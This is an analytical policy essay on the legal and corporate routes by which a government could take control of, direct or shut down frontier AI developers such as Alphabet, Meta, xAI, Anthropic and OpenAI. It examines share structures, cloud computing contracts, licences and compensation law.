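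Researchers who object can easily find other work. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that such departures had several causes, including large offers from rivals and the hope of profiting when those rivals listed on the stock market. A takeover that reduced the value of Alphabet's shares would make those offers more attractive.

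#### Google LLC

Google LLC is only a slightly narrower point of entry than Alphabet. Alphabet's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* divides Google into two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud, and puts everything else under "Other Bets". Other Bets brings in less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, so an authority that entered at Google LLC would spare the owners very little. The two Google segments are reporting categories, not companies, so an official could not enter either one on its own.

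A statute for this level would have to suspend the rights of XXVI Holdings and Alphabet, which could otherwise dismiss the official's appointees. Pichai's two jobs would also cause confusion, because he would answer to the authority as chief executive of Google and, as chief executive of Alphabet, to a board that might be suing the authority.

#### The UK company

DeepMind Technologies is the only one of the three under British law, so it is the obvious place for the British government to enter. The government could then cancel or redirect the company's research contracts and search its records. It could not direct Gemini, and the group could move the work to another company by signing new contracts. To reach the researchers as well, the government would probably have to enter Google UK, and even then it would not control the models or the chips they work with.

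Britain would also need a new law, as it did for British Steel. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo some acquisitions, but it does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. For now the government relies on cooperation. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for joint work on public services, under which the company "may offer engineering expertise".

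An American authority could appoint new directors of the British company through Google LLC, so it would not need to enter separately in London. British courts would normally recognise these directors because the shareholder would have chosen them lawfully. If the British government objected, it could tell the London staff to stop work, but it could not recall weights held in American data centres. Britain would be in a weaker position than China was in the Nexperia dispute, where local managers controlled factories that the parent needed.

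### xAI and Meta

Two other conglomerates raise the same problem in different forms. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. If xAI's weights, staff and contracts stay in a separate subsidiary, an authority could take control of that subsidiary and leave the rocket and satellite business alone. The authority would still have to check which company held the data centres. In Memphis, for example, an affiliate called CTC Property applied for permits for the gas turbines that power xAI's computers.

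SpaceX could eliminate that narrow point of entry by merging xAI into itself. American state laws generally let a parent do this with a wholly owned subsidiary without a shareholder vote. The authority would then have to take control of SpaceX, which launches American astronauts and military satellites. A government that wanted to rely on xAI as a point of entry would need a rule against such mergers, or at least a right to advance notice of them.

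Meta Superintelligence Labs appears to be a division of the parent company, Meta Platforms, Inc. The licences for Meta's Llama models support this, since they name Meta Platforms as the licensor, or its Irish subsidiary for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. If Meta Platforms also employs the researchers and holds the weights of newer models, the authority has no narrower company to take over, and any takeover would include Facebook and Instagram. In banking, the FSB warns about this arrangement, in which a parent runs a business as well as owning subsidiaries.

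Votes at Meta are even more concentrated than at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, owns about 13 per cent of the shares and controls 61 per cent of the votes, according to Porcaro. An authority that acquired his votes would control the whole company, provided the transfer did not reduce them. But funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, own 80 per cent of the joint venture behind Meta's largest data centre, in Louisiana, so the authority would also need Meta's contracts with that venture to stay in force.

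### Too little or too much

The same objection to applying bank resolution methods to AI arises in all three groups. Taking control of a small part of a conglomerate may not give control of the model, while taking control of a larger part can include businesses unrelated to the danger. At Alphabet, control of one company is enough to pass the reach test, so in theory the group suits a single point of entry. But entry at Alphabet would be among the worst choices in the economy because of the disruption it would cause.

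Congress could meet part of the objection by letting an official enter at Alphabet but use the board's powers only over Gemini, leaving Search and YouTube to the existing management. The courts could enforce that limit. Even so, users and foreign governments would have to trust an official who could dismiss the head of Search, and many would not. Other countries might also retaliate, as China did over Nexperia.

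Alphabet could also create the narrow point of entry that is now missing by moving Gemini into a separate company in advance, with its own staff, weights and computing contracts. Separation would hurt Google, whose main strength is that it makes its own chips, runs its own cloud and builds its models into its own products. Micah Hill-Smith of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that this integration could let Google do well even without the best model. Google would therefore have good reason to resist. The new company would also still depend on Google for chips and customers.

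For most purposes, a direct order about the model seems better than taking control of a company. The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would also cover a developer's affiliates, so officials would not have to find the right company or take over Google Search. Alphabet is also easier to punish than a small laboratory, because it has vast assets within reach of American courts. Fines alone might not be enough, since the bill's maximum of $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. The threat of prison for individual managers would probably be a stronger deterrent.

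A government that wants to use a model may need only a contract. The Pentagon obtained Gemini for its classified networks without appointing any directors. The Pentagon depends on Google to maintain and improve the model, but it would depend just as much on Google's engineers after a takeover.

An order works less well when officials distrust the managers who have to carry it out. A law like the one for British Steel offers a middle course. It could let officials direct the use of the Gemini weights and the machines that run them, whichever Alphabet company owned them. The officials would need enough expertise to tell whether Google's engineers were following their instructions.

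Ordering Google to stop every copy of even a single Gemini model would also stop the parts of Search and other products that use it, unless Google could switch them to an older model. Exempting Search would spare its users but leave the model running on a very large scale. Officials would therefore need to know which products depended on which model before they wrote the order, and Google would need to keep older models ready as replacements.

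## Where would control have to pass at labs tied to cloud investors?

Anthropic rents most of its computers from companies that also own its shares. Two of these companies, Amazon and Google, also resell its models and compete with it. Neither can appoint any of Anthropic's directors, so an authority that took over Amazon or Google would not control Anthropic. An authority that took over Anthropic would still depend on Amazon, Google and other suppliers for the computers that run its models. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which also has a licence to OpenAI's models.

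### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and announced that the offering had closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The buyers got a claim on profits but very little control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October.

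| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
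| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Anthropic PBC has a simpler structure than OpenAI because it has no parent company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees appoint directors but do not run the company or set its strategy.

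In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes two unusual rules for the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board before the listing. It had seven seats, and the trust filled four of them. One of those four was vacant, so the trust had appointed only half of the sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the same rules still apply, an authority that took the Class T share would have to fill the vacancy at once to be sure of a majority.

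### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The listing seems to have given this power to a smaller group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

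The exact procedure for overriding the trust is harder to establish. The pre-listing charter didn't include one, and it allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed. So loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

An authority that entered only through the trust could appoint most of the directors and then lose that power in a vote of the founders and employees. Taking the Class F share as well would probably prevent this, because the employees could no longer combine their votes with the founders'. The Class F share would be much less useful to an authority without Class T. The authority would decide shareholder votes, such as one on a merger, but the trust's directors would still choose the chief executive.

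Anthropic has considered what would happen if the Class T share passed to someone not bound by its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The authority's appointees could probably stop a dangerous model under those provisions, but their legal position would be weaker if they simply followed the government's instructions. Delaware law lets shareholders with $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock sue if its directors fail to balance the required interests.

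### What would entry at Amazon or Google reach?

Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026). Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that agreements limit Google to 14.99 per cent and Amazon to 12 per cent, although each investor can waive its own limit. Because Class N shares have no votes, both companies have a control share of zero in the weakest-link rule. An authority that entered Amazon would gain a claim on part of Anthropic's profits but no say over Anthropic's board.

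A government could seize the Class N shares instead of taking over their owners. These shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated party, so a seizure might give the government votes that Amazon and Google never had. But even if the government owned every Class A and Class N share, worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, it could not elect any directors as long as the founders voted together. If the founders deadlocked, it could choose the minority of directors whom the trust does not appoint.

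Investors can also influence a lab through money they have promised. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in instalments that depend on computing milestones. An authority in charge of Google or Amazon could look for reasons to withhold the money, but the threat would be weak because Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

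Control of the machines matters more. Anthropic calls Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its "primary cloud provider and training partner", and also sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Copies of Claude's weights are therefore almost certainly on Amazon's and Google's machines, and probably on Microsoft's. An authority that took legal control of Amazon could switch off its machines, preserve the files on them and cut off customers who buy Claude through AWS. It might not be able to use the weights, since cloud customers often encrypt their files and keep the keys.

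Switching off Amazon's machines would not stop Claude either. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software to distribute its work among several suppliers and four kinds of chip, partly to depend less on any single supplier. An authority acting from outside Anthropic would have to act at every supplier to stop Claude, whereas a board that controlled Anthropic could order its engineers to stop every copy they run.

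### The computing contracts

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. The table shows four of the largest arrangements, as reported by Zinner and by Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Reported ways to end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach that Google fails to correct |
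| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period ending in January or March 2027 |

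None of these accounts mentions a change-of-control clause, which might let a supplier withdraw if an authority took over Anthropic. The reported terms mostly stop Anthropic from leaving and do not show whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could suspend service. An authority would need to read the contracts themselves before acting.

SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, would not need such a clause because it can withdraw for any reason once the initial periods end. An authority that took control of Anthropic early in 2027 could lose these computers by that summer. At full capacity they would cost about $3.1 billion a month, so replacing them quickly would be difficult.

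The other suppliers also have reasons not to cooperate. Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Since the autumn, Anthropic has been leasing data centres for its own use, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Outside partners will still provide the buildings and electricity and manage the sites, so an authority would have to deal with more suppliers, though each would have less power over Claude.

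If an authority shut Claude down for a long time, Anthropic would also lose most of its revenue while its computing bills continued. The company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months after September.

Anthropic could pay its suppliers for some time, since it raised about $90 billion before fees from the listing and already had cash. But its total commitments are about four times those two sums combined, so a takeover could eventually make a solvent lab insolvent. The government would then have to pay the suppliers or pass a law suspending the contracts, and the suppliers would probably demand compensation.

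Amazon could also keep some of the money it owes Anthropic. It holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and can choose to recover them by set-off when they fall due. An authority counting on Amazon's payments for using or reselling Claude might not receive all of them.

### Could a government buy control at a discount?

Porcaro's argument for seizing only the shares that carry control fits Anthropic better than any other developer. His example is a company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or seize 51 per cent for $102 million and still appoint the board. At Anthropic, it would need only the Class T and Class F shares, which have no claim on profits.

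Porcaro thinks the price could be far below Anthropic's valuation, which was expected to be $1.4 trillion when he wrote. He still expects the price to be above zero, because control of the company is worth something.

#### What would the government owe?

American courts usually set compensation at market value, but nobody trades these two shares. In *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910), the Supreme Court based compensation on what the owner had lost, not on what the government had gained. On that principle, Claude's value to the armed forces would not raise the price. The trustees have no financial interest to lose, so the Class T share might cost very little.

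Founder LLC has a stronger claim, because buyers often pay extra for control of a company. If a court valued the founders' control at 5 per cent of Anthropic's worth, for example, the government would owe them $75 billion. Each founder would also keep about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

Class A shareholders could not easily claim that they had lost control, because Anthropic told them before they bought their shares that they would have almost none. They would instead argue that the takeover had reduced the value of their shares. If the price fell by 20 per cent, the holders of Class A and Class N shares would lose about $300 billion. Unless a court made the government compensate them, they would in effect pay for much of the discount.

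Porcaro thinks the investors' case may be weak if the business carries on more or less as before. A public benefit corporation does not have to maximise profits, and Anthropic warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. He thinks the case is stronger if the government shuts the company down.

However, shareholders accepted the risk that independent trustees would put Anthropic's mission ahead of profit, not the risk that an official would put the government's needs first. The Supreme Court's decision in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) may help them. After the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the court held that the owner could recover for harm to the business as well as for the use of the plant. Anthropic's shareholders could argue that the government likewise took over their whole business, even though it seized only two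 shares.

Anthropic's cloud investors might have trouble bringing a claim against the government at all. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by one of AIG's largest shareholders over the large stake the government had acquired in the insurer during its 2008 rescue. The court held that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue. At Anthropic, that decision would fall to directors the government had just appointed.

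These cases make a discount plausible but do not show how large it would be. The AIG litigation lasted years, so a government might take control of Anthropic long before it learned the price.

#### What would a seizure require?

The Constitution's compensation rule limits seizures but doesn't give the president power to make them. After *Youngstown*, the government would probably need a statute to do so, and Porcaro expects shareholders to make that argument in court. As with Alphabet's Class B shares, the statute might have to preserve the shares' voting rights after a forced transfer, or let an official use the powers attached to the shares without seizing them.

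Porcaro also concedes that engineers could leave. Taking two shares would be less likely to drive them away than taking the whole company, because employees would keep their own stock. But a fall in the share price would weaken that incentive to stay, and some would refuse to work under government control at any salary. When almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, its board gave way within days, even though it had the legal power it needed. Much of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value depends on people whom a seizure cannot force to stay, and some of its suppliers are rivals that would gladly hire them.

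### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion at the October 2025 restructuring, gives it no power to appoint directors. Its licence is more important here. Under the terms agreed at the restructuring, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products, including the weights and the code needed to run them, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

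OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through other clouds, although they normally launch on Azure first.

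A licence alone does not keep a model running. SalesCo, in the first section, could not use its licence if LabCo stopped the service, because LabCo holds the weights. Microsoft, by contrast, runs OpenAI models on its own machines and has the engineers to maintain them. If an authority took over the OpenAI Foundation and ordered every OpenAI employee to stop work, Microsoft could lawfully keep its copies running.

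The authority would have only OpenAI's rights under the contract, and the public terms do not include a right to cancel the licence at will. Bankruptcy might not end the licence either, because American law generally lets a licensee keep using patents, copyrights or trade secrets when their bankrupt owner abandons the contract, although the licensee cannot demand new versions. A special statute could let an official cancel the licence, but Microsoft would almost certainly seek compensation.

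Microsoft's models would become outdated if an authority stopped OpenAI from training new ones, but a model Microsoft already had would be no less dangerous. The authority might also be unable to control an unreleased model if Microsoft had used its research rights to obtain a copy.

The licence helps an authority that wants to keep essential services going, because hospitals and public agencies that use OpenAI's models through Azure could keep doing so even if most of OpenAI's staff walked out. Public accounts of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google describe no comparable right to keep using Claude's weights, so Claude's customers may depend more on Anthropic's staff.

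### When would the cloud company need an order or an entry of its own?

Whether entry at the lab is enough depends on what the authority wants to do. The table is an inference from the contracts and ownership rules above.

| Aim | Is entry at the lab enough? | What might be needed at the cloud company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model running | Yes, while the contracts last | An order to continue the service if the supplier tries to withdraw |
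| Stop the lab's training runs | Yes, if the engineers obey | An order to switch off the machines if they do not |
| Stop every copy of the model | No, if the cloud company can run its own | An order to stop those copies |
| Secure every copy of the weights | No | An order to find and protect stored copies, with inspections |

Large cloud companies would probably obey a lawful order, because they would risk much more by defying it than by losing a single customer. But the order would have to cover the right company. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order binds a developer, its affiliates and outsiders who knowingly act with them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not control the labs they invest in, so their stakes alone would not make them affiliates.

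A cloud company that knowingly kept a forbidden Anthropic training run going would be acting with Anthropic and break the order. Microsoft could argue that it was using its own licensed copy of an OpenAI model and was not acting with OpenAI. The authority could avoid that dispute if the law let it order anyone holding a copy of the model to stop using it. The AI Kill Switch Act might apply to Microsoft directly if Microsoft earned enough from the system, but the bill includes no power to make a supplier keep a model running. The government might be able to do that through its existing power under the Defense Production Act to put its own purchase orders ahead of private ones.

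A second point of entry, at the cloud company, makes sense only if that company defies an order or officials cannot trust it to report what it has done. It would be a last resort even at Amazon, where the cloud business has its own subsidiary, Amazon Web Services, Inc. The authority could leave Amazon's retail business alone, but it would still control computers used by banks, public agencies and rival AI developers. Google and Microsoft have no comparably separate cloud company to enter. Because Anthropic spreads its work among suppliers, taking over one of them would leave Claude running at the others.

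Orders to the suppliers should therefore take effect at the same moment as the lab's takeover. If they came a day later, someone could use the lab's accounts to copy the weights from one cloud to another, or download them to a machine that no order covered.
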